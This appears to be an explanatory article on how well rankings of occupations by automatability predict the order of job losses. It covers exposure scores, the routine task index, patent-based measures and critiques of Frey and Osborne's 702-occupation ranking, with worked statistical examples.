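# Which occupations automation displaces first, and how well the order has been forecast

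## What a forecast of displacement order claims and how to check it

Automation reaches different occupations at different times. Telephone operators and typists have almost vanished from offices in rich countries, while hairdressers are still in business. For about two decades, researchers have tried to predict such differences by ranking occupations according to how easily machines could do their work. One ranking, by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, became famous for putting 47 per cent of US employment at high risk of automation. Many readers treat these rankings as forecasts of which jobs will go first.

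A forecast of displacement order combines two claims. The first is that machines can do more of the work in some occupations than in others, and the second is that employment will fall first in the occupations where machines can do the most. A ranking can be right about what machines can do and still be wrong about the order of job losses, because many things affect whether that capability reduces employment.

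### Occupations, tasks and exposure

In official statistics, an occupation is a category of jobs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics Frequently Asked Questions* defines it as "a set of activities or tasks that employees are paid to perform". Statisticians classify jobs by duties, not titles, so two people who both call themselves project managers may belong to different occupations. The current US classification has 867 detailed occupations, including "customer service representatives". A task is one unit of work within an occupation, such as answering a billing question.

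Automatability is how far current or foreseeable machines could technically do an occupation's tasks. Exposure is a looser measure of how much of an occupation's work a technology could do or speed up. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) supplied the most widely used version for large language models, the text-producing AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT. It counted a task as exposed if access to such a model, or to software built on it, would at least halve the time a person needs with no loss of quality. About 15 per cent of US workers' tasks met that test with the model alone, and between 47 and 56 per cent met it with additional software. This definition does not separate technology that helps a worker from technology that replaces one. Some newer scores measure observed exposure, which also accounts for whether people actually use AI for the tasks.

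Researchers disagree on what an exposure score means. According to *Workers’ exposure to AI* (2026), a brief from the United Nations' International Labour Organization (ILO), some treat it as a risk of automation, others as a potential for assistance, and others as a sign of change to come. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) calls the scores "signals, not forecasts".

Displacement is the loss of jobs in an occupation because machines took over its work. A fall in employment is not enough to establish it. The ILO brief gives the example of typewriter mechanics, who cleaned typebars and repaired ribbon mechanisms. Their occupation disappeared when offices stopped needing typewriters, without any robot taking over the repairs. By this definition they were not displaced, and a ranking based on whether machines could repair typewriters would have placed them among the safest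 workers.

An occupation can also be fully exposed and still grow. Suppose 100 workers make 100 units of something a week, and a machine halves the time each of their tasks takes. All their work now counts as exposed, and 50 people could produce the old output. If labour is the only cost and firms pass on the whole saving, the price also halves. Employment then depends on the demand elasticity, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one per cent. With a constant elasticity ε, halving the price multiplies purchases by 2^ε. Each unit needs half the labour, so employment changes by a factor of 2^(ε−1). Firms would need about 71 workers at an elasticity of 0.5, 100 at 1 and about 141 at 1.5. Real firms have other costs and keep some of the savings, but this mechanism is a common explanation for job growth after automation, including the growth in US bank teller jobs in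 the decades after cash machines arrived.

### From a capable machine to a lost job

After a machine becomes able to do a task, firms have to adopt it and reorganise work around it, and customers respond to the new price or quality. Only then do firms hire fewer people or dismiss some. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) describes exposure, adoption, task reassignment and employment change as "separate stages". The order of occupations can change at each stage.

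Adoption is largely a matter of cost. In the model that Banerjee and colleagues propose, a firm gives each task to whichever worker or AI system is cheapest after allowing for risk. The cost of the AI system includes a fixed development cost spread over all its uses, a running cost, and a penalty for unreliability, breaches of rules and damage to reputation. A task may therefore stay with people because it comes up too rarely to recover the development cost, or because mistakes are expensive. The model gives conditions for adoption and makes no forecast, but the same logic applies to older machines. In the 2000s Nissan used robots on many of its assembly lines in Japan but on far fewer in India. The robots were equally capable in both countries, but wages in India were about a tenth as high. A well-paid occupation that is only moderately automatable can therefore lose jobs before a badly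 paid one that machines could take over entirely.

Reorganisation further weakens the link between what automation can do and which jobs it displaces. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reviews experiments on generative AI and finds productivity gains of 20 to 60 per cent in controlled trials but 15 to 30 per cent in field experiments, which suggests that fitting a tool into a real workplace reduces its benefit. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) distinguishes two ways firms can respond: changing the mix of jobs they advertise and changing the tasks within comparable jobs. Occupational statistics do not record the change when a firm rewrites a job but keeps the worker.

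A ranking by average exposure alone ignores how exposure is spread over a job's tasks. Two jobs with an average exposure of 60 per cent would rank equally, even if AI could do about 60 per cent of every task in the first job but three out of five tasks completely in the second and the remaining two not at all. The worker in the second job can hand over three tasks and spend the time on the other two. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025) makes this distinction and reserves the label "displacement roles" for jobs with high average exposure and little variation between tasks.

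*Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates AI systems and people competing for a few hundred positions at different elasticities of demand. Unemployment rose by 7.2 percentage points at an elasticity of 1.5, by 0.7 points at 4, and by 0.3 points at 8, which was too little to distinguish from zero. AI did about a third of the work in every case. In the example of the 100 workers, an elasticity of 1.5 was enough for employment to grow, probably because the machine only made people faster, whereas the simulated AI systems fill positions themselves. The elasticity at which employment stops falling therefore depends on the kind of automation, and a simulation cannot determine which kind a real occupation will face.

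The same simulation shows why counts of layoffs can mislead. At an elasticity of 1.5, 21.6 fewer people had work at the end. Reduced hiring accounted for 13.0 of them and dismissals for only 8.6, since most dismissed workers later found another position. At an elasticity of 2, dismissals accounted for the larger share. Where firms shrink mainly by not hiring, the speed depends on how many workers leave voluntarily. If a tenth of an occupation's workers leave each year and nobody replaces them, the occupation halves in about seven years without any dismissals. If three per cent leave, it takes about 23 years. Two equally automatable occupations can therefore shrink at very different times because their workers leave at different rates.

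### Order, speed and size

A forecast of displacement can be right or wrong separately about order (which occupations shrink before others), speed (how long the shrinking takes) and size (how many jobs are lost). Suppose someone predicts that one occupation will lose half its jobs within five years and another will lose a tenth, but after twenty-five years they have lost 15 per cent and 3 per cent. The forecast was right about the order but badly wrong about the speed and size.

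Exposure scores can indicate at most the order of displacement, not its timing. Eloundou and colleagues explicitly made no prediction about when firms would adopt language models. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues add that the usual measures assess whether automation is feasible and leave out the economic, legal and social factors that determine how likely and how fast it is. Theory also gives limited help with speed, because most models compare the labour market before a technology arrives with the market after it has settled, and leave out the years in between.

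A backtest compares an earlier forecast with what later happened. For order, the usual yardstick is a rank correlation, a number from −1 to 1 that expresses how closely two orderings agree. Spearman's version, the most common, is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of occupations and d is the gap between an occupation's predicted and actual place. Suppose a forecaster expects five occupations to shrink in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and they in fact shrink in the order 2, 1, 3, 5, 4.

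| Occupation | Predicted place | Actual place | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The squared differences sum to 4, so the coefficient is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. An exact match would give 1 and a complete reversal −1.

A score of 0.8 is not impressive for a short list. Five occupations can be ordered in 120 ways, and eight of those score 0.8 or better, so a random guess does this well about once in fifteen attempts. The score is also the same whether the occupations shrank over two years or forty, and whether they lost 9 per cent of their jobs or 90. If the researcher ranks occupations by their change in employment, as is common, the score could be 0.8 even when all five grew, provided that they grew at different rates. Swapping the top two occupations in an otherwise correct forecast lowers the score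 as much as swapping the bottom two, although anyone who asks which jobs go first cares mostly about the top.

### The records and their traps

The predictions in a backtest usually start from O*NET, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor. It profiles more than 900 occupations, contains over 19,000 task statements and is updated quarterly. Lund and colleagues note that the updates since 2023 have added, dropped and re-rated tasks, so a score from 2023 describes jobs that have since changed a little.

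Researchers in the United States have three main sources for checking a forecast against what happened. The Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics survey asks employers how many people they employ in each of about 830 occupations. It covers 1.1 million establishments over three years but excludes self-employed workers, such as freelance translators and taxi drivers who own their cars. The Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of households, includes the self-employed but is far smaller. A Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) report to Congress gives the sample as 60,000 eligible households, and each respondent now represents about 3,500 people, up from about 2,100 twenty years ago. The estimate for an occupation of 70,000 people would rest on about 20 respondents, so a few different answers could look like a collapse in employment. Payroll records, from payroll companies or government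 systems, follow large numbers of workers month by month, often with their ages. However, a payroll company's clients are not a random sample of employers, and researchers must match job titles to official occupations themselves.

A backtest requires comparisons over time, which all these sources make difficult. The Bureau of Labor Statistics does not encourage such comparisons with its employer survey. In a 2010 revision, statisticians widened the occupation of market research analysts to include people who create marketing campaigns without doing any research. Joining the old figures to the new ones would make this wider definition look like a rise in employment. The household survey has similar breaks. The Bureau's *Historical comparability of occupation and industry data from the Current Population Survey* describes one in January 2011, when some occupations kept their titles but changed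 in scope. Another new classification in January 2020 introduced errors, and the Bureau's *Corrections to Current Population Survey Estimates for January through July 2020* (2020) mainly affected a small number of occupations.

The pandemic added to these problems by lowering response rates to the employer survey in 2020 and 2021. The survey pools three years of answers, so its May 2023 estimates still included some from November 2020. Pooling also makes a sudden fall in employment appear late and more gradual than it was.

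Recessions can be mistaken for automation because exposure scores tend to be higher for cognitive and clerical work, which the business cycle affects differently from other work. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) reports conflicting results from a statistical test of nine broad occupational groups across countries. The test found weaker employment growth in exposed groups where an index of AI hiring was high, under all five ways of coding exposure, as expected if AI displaces workers. Yet employment growth itself was higher in the more exposed groups, the reverse of what displacement would produce. According to *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research*, a column from the US research organisation Equitable Growth, most studies that link exposure to employment cannot isolate AI from other forces in the economy.

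Offshoring, the transfer of work to other countries, is even harder to rule out because it often affects the same jobs as automation. Work that follows explicit rules, such as doing calculations or checking documents for errors, is easy both to program and to send abroad. A ranking of occupations by how rule-bound they are could therefore predict declines correctly even if the jobs had moved abroad rather than been automated. Some work that isn't routine, such as technical support and reading X-rays, can also be sent abroad.

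No survey can record how employment would have changed without automation. If employment in an occupation fell by 10 per cent but would otherwise have grown by 15 per cent, automation reduced it by 25 per cent of its original level, and if it would have fallen by 10 per cent anyway, automation had no effect on the number of jobs. Researchers usually try to estimate the effect by comparing exposed occupations with less exposed ones. But workers who lose their jobs look for similar ones, and the ILO brief places highly exposed occupations at the centre of a dense network of shared skills and career moves. When accountants lose work, some will compete for jobs in auditing and compliance, which makes those occupations a poor comparison for accounting. Manual, care and craft occupations are at the edge of the network and mostly avoid this problem, but a roofer's job differs from an accountant's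 in so many other ways that comparing them reveals little about AI's effect.

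## Rankings by routine tasks and by patents, tested on the twentieth century

The best-known ranking from before the current wave of AI orders occupations by how much of their work follows explicit rules. It goes back to *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003). Computers carry out stored instructions quickly and exactly, so the three economists called a task routine if a machine could do it by following programmed rules. Moving a windscreen into place on an assembly line is routine in this sense, and so is most bookkeeping. Driving through city traffic and reading scrawled handwriting on a cheque were not, because nobody could write down the rules people follow to do them.

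Whether a task is routine has little to do with its difficulty, since most adults find driving, which is nonroutine, easier than keeping accounts, which is routine. Autor and colleagues predicted that cheap computers would replace people in routine tasks and raise demand for people who solve problems, manage others or handle complex communication. They expected little effect on nonroutine manual work such as cleaning. They also allowed that the boundary could move, writing that nonroutine cognitive tasks "do not (yet) lend themselves to computerization". Machines now drive in city traffic and read handwriting, so the paper's examples of nonroutine tasks reflect the limits of programming around 2000 rather than permanent ones.

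### Turning job descriptions into one number

To rank occupations, the economists needed a measure of routine work that predated computers, or nearly did. They used the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, the predecessor of O*NET, for which government examiners visited workplaces and rated more than 12,000 detailed occupations on 44 dimensions. Autor and colleagues picked two dimensions to represent routine work (adapting to set limits, tolerances or standards, and finger dexterity), two to represent abstract work (planning and directing activities, and mathematical reasoning), and one to represent nonroutine manual work (coordination of eye, hand and foot).

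David Autor and David Dorn later combined these ratings into a single index, which they published in 2013 and which many economists still use:

RTI = ln(R) − ln(M) − ln(A)

RTI stands for routine task intensity, and R, M and A are an occupation's routine, manual and abstract task content. The formula equals the logarithm of R / (M × A), so an occupation scores high when its routine content is large relative to the other two. The inputs below are invented, on a scale from 0 to 10.

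| Occupation | Routine | Manual | Abstract | R / (M × A) | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | 8 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1.39 |
| Janitor | 2 | 6 | 1 | 1/3 | −1.10 |
| Manager | 3 | 1 | 9 | 1/3 | −1.10 |

The clerk ranks as the most automatable of the three. The janitor and the manager tie, although one job is badly paid and the other well paid. This reflects the index's most distinctive prediction, that computers should reduce employment in the middle of the pay scale and spare both ends, a pattern economists call polarisation.

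The index is very sensitive to changes in low scores. Raising the clerk's manual score from 1 to 2 lowers the index by 0.69, as much as raising it from 4 to 8 would. The ratings also have no natural scale, as Autor and colleagues acknowledged, so a rating of 8 doesn't mean twice as much routine work as a rating of 4. An occupation's exact place is therefore partly arbitrary, because it depends on how examiners scored jobs in the 1970s, and the broad groups are more reliable than the order within them.

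### The record after 1960

Autor and colleagues combined the 1977 ratings of each occupation with census and survey data on people's occupations from 1960 to 1998. They expressed each kind of task as a percentile of its 1960 distribution, so the average started at 50. Because they held the ratings fixed, any later change in the average came from workers shifting between occupations.

Between 1970 and 1998 the average for routine cognitive tasks fell by 8.7 points and the average for routine manual tasks by 4.3. Analytic tasks rose by 6.8 points and interactive tasks, such as managing people, by 11.5. The timing supports the computer explanation, since both kinds of routine work grew in the 1960s and began to fall only afterwards. The shifts were also concentrated in the industries that adopted computers fastest, whereas in the 1960s the link with those industries was small and statistically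 insignificant.

The theory was less accurate for nonroutine manual work, which it predicted computers would leave alone. This work declined in every decade, and fastest in the 1960s. Something other than computers was shrinking those occupations, and no one could have predicted that from a ranking by routine content.

Autor and Dorn tested the index by comparing places. They divided the mainland United States into 722 local labour markets and measured the share of each area's 1980 employment in occupations that scored in the top third. Over the next 25 years, the areas that began with more routine work adopted more information technology and moved more workers out of routine jobs. Low-wage service jobs, such as cleaning, food preparation and personal care, grew faster in these areas, but other low-skilled jobs did not. Earnings there also grew more at the top and the bottom than in the middle.

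Nationally, machine operators and assemblers fell from about a tenth of all hours worked in 1980 to about a twentieth in 2005, while service occupations rose from about 10 to about 13 per cent. The share of clerical and retail sales work also fell, but by a much smaller proportion, although clerks score at least as high on the index as most factory workers. The index correctly predicted that both groups would decline and that managers and cleaners would not, but it predicted poorly which of the two declining groups would shrink faster. Trade may explain part of the difference, since factories could move abroad more easily than receptionists' jobs in local offices.

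### How much of this was a forecast

Almost all of these tests fitted the rankings to employment changes that were already known. The 2003 paper covers employment up to 1998, and the 2013 index covers employment up to 2005. Hindsight could have affected the choice of ratings, though not the ratings themselves, which examiners made before most of the declines. When Autor and colleagues chose five of the 44 measures, they already knew that computers had taken over much of the work of bookkeepers, cashiers and telephone operators, and they gave these occupations as examples. They chose the measures by reading the definitions and looking at which occupations scored high, rather than by searching for the best fit to employment, which reduces the problem but does not remove it.

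The paper includes what its authors call a predictive test, but the outcome is computer use, not job losses. They calculated how routine the work of 140 industries was in 1960 and compared it with the share of each industry's workers who used a computer in 1997. If two industries were 10 percentage points apart in routine work in 1960, a wide gap, the more routine one ranked on average 19 percentile points higher in computer use. The relationship was statistically strong but explained only a tenth of the variation between industries. Someone with this ranking in 1960 would have done better than chance at naming the industries that computerised most, but would still have made many mistakes.

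The fairest test of the index uses years after its publication. Researchers have run such a test for 2013 to 2018, comparing the index with Frey and Osborne's ranking.

### Ranking occupations by patents

The routine index needs someone to decide in advance what machines can do. Patents avoid this because inventors describe what their machines do. In 2020 Michael Webb, then an economist at Stanford, developed a widely used patent-based measure. He selected the patents for one technology, such as industrial robots, and used software to extract verb-noun pairs from their titles. A title about diagnosing a disease would yield "diagnose, disease". He extracted the same kind of pairs from the O*NET task descriptions. A task scored high if its pairs were common in the patents, and an occupation's score was the average of its task scores, weighted by each task's importance.

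Webb tested the method on robots and software before applying it to AI. He compared occupations within the same industry from 1980 to 2010. The employment share of an occupation at the 75th percentile of robot exposure fell by 9 to 18 per cent relative to one at the 25th percentile, depending on the statistical controls. For software, the relative fall was 7 to 11 per cent. Wages in exposed occupations also fell, more for robots than for software.

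The effects are sizeable and in the predicted direction, but Webb used patents from the whole period to explain employment in the same period. A forecaster in 1980 would not have had them. A forecast from patent scores also relies on what inventors have already made. Sartor, Seamans and Thompson (2026), in *How exposed is work to robotics?*, object that Webb's robot score reflects programmed machines for repetitive work, mostly in factories. Their alternative rates 16 capabilities that robots might acquire, such as moving over rough ground, against the abilities each occupation needs. Pile-driver operators rank as the most exposed of 774 occupations, and airline pilots rank 14th. Sartor and colleagues describe the result as an upper bound, and nobody can backtest it yet because the robots it assumes are still in development.

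### A century and a half of inventions

Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Technology and Labor Markets*, extended the patent method to the years from 1850 to 2020, which makes theirs the longest test of any ranking of this kind. They worked in these steps:

1. They collected US patents issued since 1836 and had a language model summarise what was new in each one.
2. They had a language model with web search list the tasks of every census occupation in every decade from 1850 to 2010, about 14 tasks per occupation, because official descriptions begin only in 1939.
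3. They converted each patent summary and each task into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that a computer can calculate how similar two texts are.
4. They counted a task as exposed to a patent if the pair was among the 5 per cent most similar for that decade. A task's score is the share of the decade's patents to which it is exposed.
5. They averaged the scores over each occupation's tasks, and also calculated how unevenly the exposure was spread between them.
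6. They compared these figures with the growth of employment in the occupation over the same decade or two.

Many of the matches are what a historian would expect. The patents for automatic telephone exchanges match telephone operators, the refrigerator matches ice dealers and the washing machine matches laundresses. Others show the limits of comparing texts. The closest match for a spindle used in cotton-picking machines is textile weavers, although the machine replaced field workers. A calculating machine matches accountants, whom it probably helped. Liu and colleagues say that their measure of exposure can include technology that complements workers.

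An occupation whose average exposure was one standard deviation higher had employment growth 11 to 13 percentage points lower over the decade. With average exposure held constant, growth was 6 to 7 points higher where exposure was one standard deviation more concentrated in a few tasks, presumably because workers moved their time to their other tasks. Where the number of patents relevant to an industry grew one standard deviation faster, employment across its occupations grew 8 to 10 points more over the decade, so an exposed occupation in such an industry could still expand.

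Inventors may aim at occupations where workers are scarce or expensive, in which case the labour market would be driving the patents. To check this, Liu and colleagues predicted each field's patents from earlier breakthroughs in other fields. Advances in information storage, for example, led to more patents in computing. The estimated effect on employment was about the same size when based only on these predicted patents, which suggests that technology was reducing employment.

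A forecast of order depends more on how the effect compares with the total variation between occupations. Employment growth per decade had a standard deviation of about 75 per cent, because occupations rise and fall for many reasons. When Liu and colleagues used average exposure alone, as a simple ranking would, the effect was only 6 to 7 points. Dividing 6.5 by 75 gives a correlation of roughly −0.09, so exposure accounts for less than 1 per cent of the variation in growth. If both quantities followed a bell curve, the more exposed of two randomly chosen occupations would have the weaker growth in about 53 cases out of 100. This is a rough calculation that ignores the study's statistical controls and noise in old census data. An effect of this size can evidently reshape the workforce over a century, but it is little help in predicting which of two occupations will shrink first.

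Liu and colleagues found that employment losses kept growing for about fifty years after a given decade's patents, then levelled off. This slow build-up helps long-range forecasters, and so does the stability of the ranking. The correlation between occupations' exposure in one decade and the next was about 0.9, so ranking them by the last decade's patents would have produced nearly the same list as ranking them by the next decade's.

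The task lists may be biased by hindsight because a language model wrote them. Its training text covers the end of ice delivery, so its description of an ice dealer's work in 1910 may lean towards the parts that machines later took over. Liu and colleagues found the lists similar to official descriptions for 1940, 1980 and 2010, but no such check is possible for decades before 1940.

### Where the patent ranking failed and whom it hit

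From 1880 to 1920, the decades of electrification and mass production, the ranking had no clear relationship with employment. The census changed its definitions of occupations in those years, which may have hidden an effect. Liu and colleagues also suggest that immigration and wider markets increased factory employment, and that the new machines worked alongside people more than later ones did. After 1910 the relationship was clear, and it was about equally strong before and after the 1960s.

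Office work would have been even harder to forecast. Exposure of manual tasks was associated with falling employment throughout the twentieth century. Exposure of cognitive tasks was associated with rising employment until the 1960s and falling employment afterwards, probably because adding machines and typewriters made clerks more useful while computers replaced part of their work. Someone relying on the first half of the century would therefore have forecast growth for exposed clerical occupations just before they began to lose jobs. Interpersonal tasks had low exposure in every period, and their exposure had no consistent link with employment.

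The kind of work that new technology affected also changed. *Technology-Skill Complementarity and Labor Displacement* (Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2021) compared three waves of important patents. Inventions of the 1880s and of the 1920s and 1930s related mainly to manual work, while those of the computer era related much more to cognitive work. In a later presentation of the research, Kogan and colleagues reported that employment and wages fell in exposed occupations, and that the most exposed occupations had changed over time. The order in one wave is therefore weak evidence for the order in the next.

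Occupational averages don't show which workers within an occupation lose. Liu and colleagues followed age groups through successive censuses and found that employment in exposed occupations fell among people already working in them, as well as because fewer young people entered. When they used average exposure alone, the losses grew steadily with age. The occupations that shrank because of technology disproportionately had less-educated and mostly male workforces, and after 1980 they were in the middle of the pay scale, as the routine index implies.

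Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2023), in *Technology and Labor Displacement*, separated patents that save labour from those that augment it and linked both to US administrative records of individual earnings. Exposure to labour-saving technology reduced workers' earnings. In the 2023 version, they also found that it made job loss more likely for all groups of workers, while labour-augmenting technology mainly harmed older or highly paid ones. One explanation is that new tools raise the value of an occupation's work but make the skills of its most experienced people obsolete. Employment in an occupation can therefore hold steady or even grow while many of its workers lose pay or work, and a ranking that predicts occupational employment would miss these losses.

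### Change within occupations

All these tests measure change in the number of people in each occupation. If machines mostly change what people do within their occupations, even a perfect ranking would describe a minor part of what happens. Freeman, Ganguli and Handel, in *Within Occupation Changes Dominate Changes in What Workers Do*, measured both kinds of change from 2005 to 2015. They combined O*NET survey answers about how automated, repetitive or independent people's jobs were with employment in 371 occupations, which covered about 60 per cent of US workers.

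Their method, a shift-share decomposition, splits the change in an average into parts. Suppose half of all workers are typists and half are carers, and that 80 per cent of typists and 20 per cent of carers do repetitive work, so the average is 50 per cent. Ten years later typists are only 40 per cent of the workforce, but repetitive work has become more common in both occupations, at 90 and 30 per cent, so the average is 54 per cent. The movement out of typing lowered the average by 6 points, and the change inside the two occupations raised it by 10. The method generally also produces a small interaction term, which is zero here.

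The actual figures for repetitive motions follow the same pattern. The share of workers who spent much of their time on them rose from 47.9 to 48.7 per cent. Workers moved out of repetitive occupations, which by itself would have reduced the share by 0.6 percentage points, but change within occupations raised it by 1.3. The share of people who called their jobs highly automated fell from 17.4 to 14.3 per cent, and nearly all of that fall also came from within occupations. Freeman and colleagues found that change within occupations dominated for all 17 job characteristics they examined in detail, and for 222 of the 244 survey questions. They cite similar results from Europe, where Martina Bisello and colleagues found that it dominated for seven of eight characteristics between 1995 and 2015.

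Freeman and colleagues then tested the assumption behind the rankings, that an occupation's characteristics predict later changes in its employment. An occupation's level of automation in 2005 explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in how its share of employment changed by 2015, and repetitiveness explained even less. No characteristic in the surveys had a correlation above 0.20 with the later change, so none explained more than about 4 per cent of the variation.

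This is weaker evidence against the routine index than it seems. The survey measures how automated a job already is, and an occupation that machines have largely taken over may have little left to automate. Freeman and colleagues also measured change in each occupation's share of total employment. The biggest gain was 0.4 percentage points, and a small occupation could disappear entirely with very little change on this measure. The data cover only ten years, which is short if the effects of new technology take about fifty to build up, and that decade included a severe recession.

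The finding that employment shifted little between occupations is harder to discount. The correlation between an occupation's employment in 2005 and in 2015 was 0.983, and about one worker in thirteen would have had to change occupation to turn the 2005 distribution into that of 2015. That shift includes the decade's displacement by automation along with the effects of every other reason that occupations grow or shrink. Meanwhile, technology kept entering jobs that continued to exist. Freeman and colleagues report that the average number of kinds of software used per occupation rose from 12.5 to 15.8 between 2015 and 2018, and that nine-tenths of the increase happened within occupations. Autor and colleagues had similarly found that, in the earlier period, changes in tasks within occupations accounted for almost half of the rise in demand for college graduates that they attributed to computers.

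## Frey and Osborne's ranking of 702 occupations

The routine index classed driving in traffic as beyond machines, but in 2010 Google announced that it had modified several Toyotas to drive themselves. Frey and Osborne (2013) argued in *The Future of Employment* that machines no longer needed written rules if they could learn from enough examples. They thought almost any task could already be automated with enough data, unless it involved one of three "bottlenecks": perceiving and handling objects in cluttered surroundings, creative intelligence, and social intelligence. They expected machines to take over legal writing and truck driving soon, but not persuasion.

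Under the routine index, manual service jobs are safe from automation, but this argument gave Frey and Osborne no reason to exempt them. They predicted that job losses, until then concentrated in middle-income jobs, would fall mainly on low-paid, low-skilled workers.

### From 70 labels to 702 scores

Frey and Osborne and a group of machine-learning researchers began the ranking by labelling 70 occupations by hand, drawing on a workshop at Oxford. They chose the occupations they felt surest about, read the O*NET description of each, and asked whether state-of-the-art equipment could do its tasks, "conditional on the availability of big data". An occupation received a 1 if they thought machines could do every task, and otherwise a 0. They allowed for some simplification of the work, such as putting barcode stickers on a warehouse floor so that robots need not recognise their surroundings.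 The 37 occupations that received a 1 included cashiers, taxi drivers, paralegals and credit analysts, and the 33 that received a 0 included dentists, clergy, hairdressers and plumbers.

To extend these labels to other occupations, Frey and Osborne chose nine O*NET ratings to represent the bottlenecks:

- **Perception and manipulation:** finger dexterity, manual dexterity, and work in cramped spaces or awkward positions.
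- **Creative intelligence:** originality and knowledge of fine arts.
- **Social intelligence:** social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and assisting and caring for others.

Eight of the nine ratings measure the level of ability a job requires. For manual dexterity, for example, screwing in a light bulb requires a low level, packing oranges quickly into crates requires a medium level, and performing open-heart surgery requires a high level.

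They then trained a statistical model, a Gaussian process classifier, on the 70 labelled occupations. It gives each occupation a hidden value f for automatability, on the assumption that occupations with similar ratings have similar values, and converts it into a probability:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

A value of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, about 0.85 gives 0.7, and about 4.6 gives 0.99. The model assigns a probability of roughly 0.5 to an occupation that resembles none of the labelled ones. The effect of one rating can depend on the others, which a weighted sum would not allow. For example, persuasion might matter only in jobs that need little dexterity.

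Frey and Osborne tested the model by training it on half of the labelled occupations and predicting the labels of the other half, repeating this with 100 random splits. Given one occupation labelled automatable and one labelled not automatable, the model ranked the first as more automatable about 89% of the time, compared with 83% for a simpler linear version. That is good performance, but the test measures agreement with the experts' opinions. If the experts were wrong about accountants, a model that repeated their error would have scored better. The test also used only clear cases, so the model was probably less accurate on the other 632 occupations.

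The final scores cover 702 occupations, which employed 138 million people in 2010. Rank 1 is the least automatable.

| Rank | Occupation | Experts' label | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recreational therapists | None | 0.003 |
| 115 | Lawyers | Not automatable | 0.035 |
| 123 | Writers and authors | None | 0.038 |
| 262 | Surveyors | Automatable | 0.38 |
| 293 | Computer programmers | None | 0.48 |
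| 431 | Heavy truck drivers | None | 0.79 |
| 535 | Roofers | None | 0.90 |
| 589 | Accountants and auditors | Automatable | 0.94 |
| 592 | Waiters and waitresses | Not automatable | 0.94 |
| 698 | Insurance underwriters | Automatable | 0.99 |
| 702 | Telemarketers | None | 0.99 |

The experts thought that machines could not do a waiter's job, but the model gave waiters a high probability of automation. For six of the 70 labelled occupations, the model's final score fell on the opposite side of 0.5 from the experts' label. Frey and Osborne treated the labels as noisy measurements and considered the model's ability to correct mistakes an advantage. But the experts may have been right about waiters, and the nine ratings may miss whatever makes them hard to replace.

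Frey and Osborne called a score of 0.7 or more high risk and a score below 0.3 low risk. By that rule, 47 per cent of US employment was at high risk, 19 per cent at medium risk and 33 per cent at low risk. The high-risk group included factory workers, most workers in transport, logistics and office support, and many in sales, services and construction.

### Did they make a forecast?

Frey and Osborne's figure of 47 per cent described what technology could potentially replace "over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". "We make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated," they wrote, and they also declined to forecast changes in the mix of occupations. They said they had left out wages and the price of machines, regulation and political resistance, the difficulty of predicting technical progress, and the possibility that automating some tasks would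 free workers for others.

Frey and Osborne wrote that the probability scale "can be seen as a rough timeline", with high-scoring occupations likely to be automated relatively soon. Because many occupations scored near 0 or 1 and few scored in between, they inferred that automation would come in two waves. The first would affect transport, office and factory jobs. After a plateau, the second would begin once engineers had overcome the creative and social bottlenecks.

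The method does not support this reading, because the experts considered whether machines could do a job, not when they would, so the model's training data contained no dates. A score of 0.98 rather than 0.80 means a higher estimated probability that the experts would have judged the job automatable. Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, add that the plateau is probably an artefact, because the formula that converts f into a probability tends to push scores towards the ends of the scale and the experts had split the 70 occupations almost evenly.

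Other researchers set firmer dates than Frey and Osborne had. A 2015 Australian study that copied their method gave 40 per cent of jobs a high probability of automation within 10 to 15 years. In 2018 an Irish government advisory group, relying partly on Frey and Osborne's scores, estimated that digital technology would reduce employment by 46,000 jobs over five years, compared with growth forecasts that ignored it. Both forecast the speed and size of automation's effects, which Frey and Osborne had said they were not doing.

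### Objections to the labels, the dexterity ratings and the cut-off

Coelli and Borland, two economists at the University of Melbourne, traced most of the method's problems to the labels. Their main example is accountants and auditors, an occupation the experts labelled 1, meaning fully automatable. O*NET listed 17 tasks for it, including supervising audits, interviewing workers, discussing regulation with company officials and designing accounting systems. Coelli and Borland added that much of the work is interpretation, which economists in 2019 usually considered beyond AI. Language models have since weakened that point. The rest of their objection holds, because an occupation qualified for a label of 1 only if machines could do every task with the equipment of 2013.

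The question's wording also made automation look easier than it was, because the experts had to assume that the data were available, and collecting information is a large part of many skilled jobs. Of the 13 professional and technical occupations labelled automatable, 12 have average or above-average O*NET ratings for getting information. Frey and Osborne do not explain how they combined the experts' opinions. Coelli and Borland also suspect that specialists in a technology tend to overrate its effects.

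If handling objects is a bottleneck to automation, occupations that require more of it should have lower risk scores. Coelli and Borland found the opposite across 698 occupations. Jobs that involved more finger dexterity, manual dexterity or cramped work tended to score higher. Frey and Osborne's averages for manual dexterity were 22 in the low-risk group, 34 in the medium-risk group and 36 in the high-risk group. Among the 70 labelled occupations, there was no clear relationship in either direction.

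One likely reason dexterity did little to lower an occupation's score is that jobs with much manual work usually need less negotiation and originality, and the model learned mainly from those ratings. Coelli and Borland also tried simpler models and still found little sign that dexterity protected an occupation, so they blamed the training labels. A true bottleneck to automation should protect a job by itself. Roofers work at awkward angles on irregular surfaces, which was enough to prevent robots from doing the job in 2013, however little negotiation it involved, yet the model scored it 0.90.

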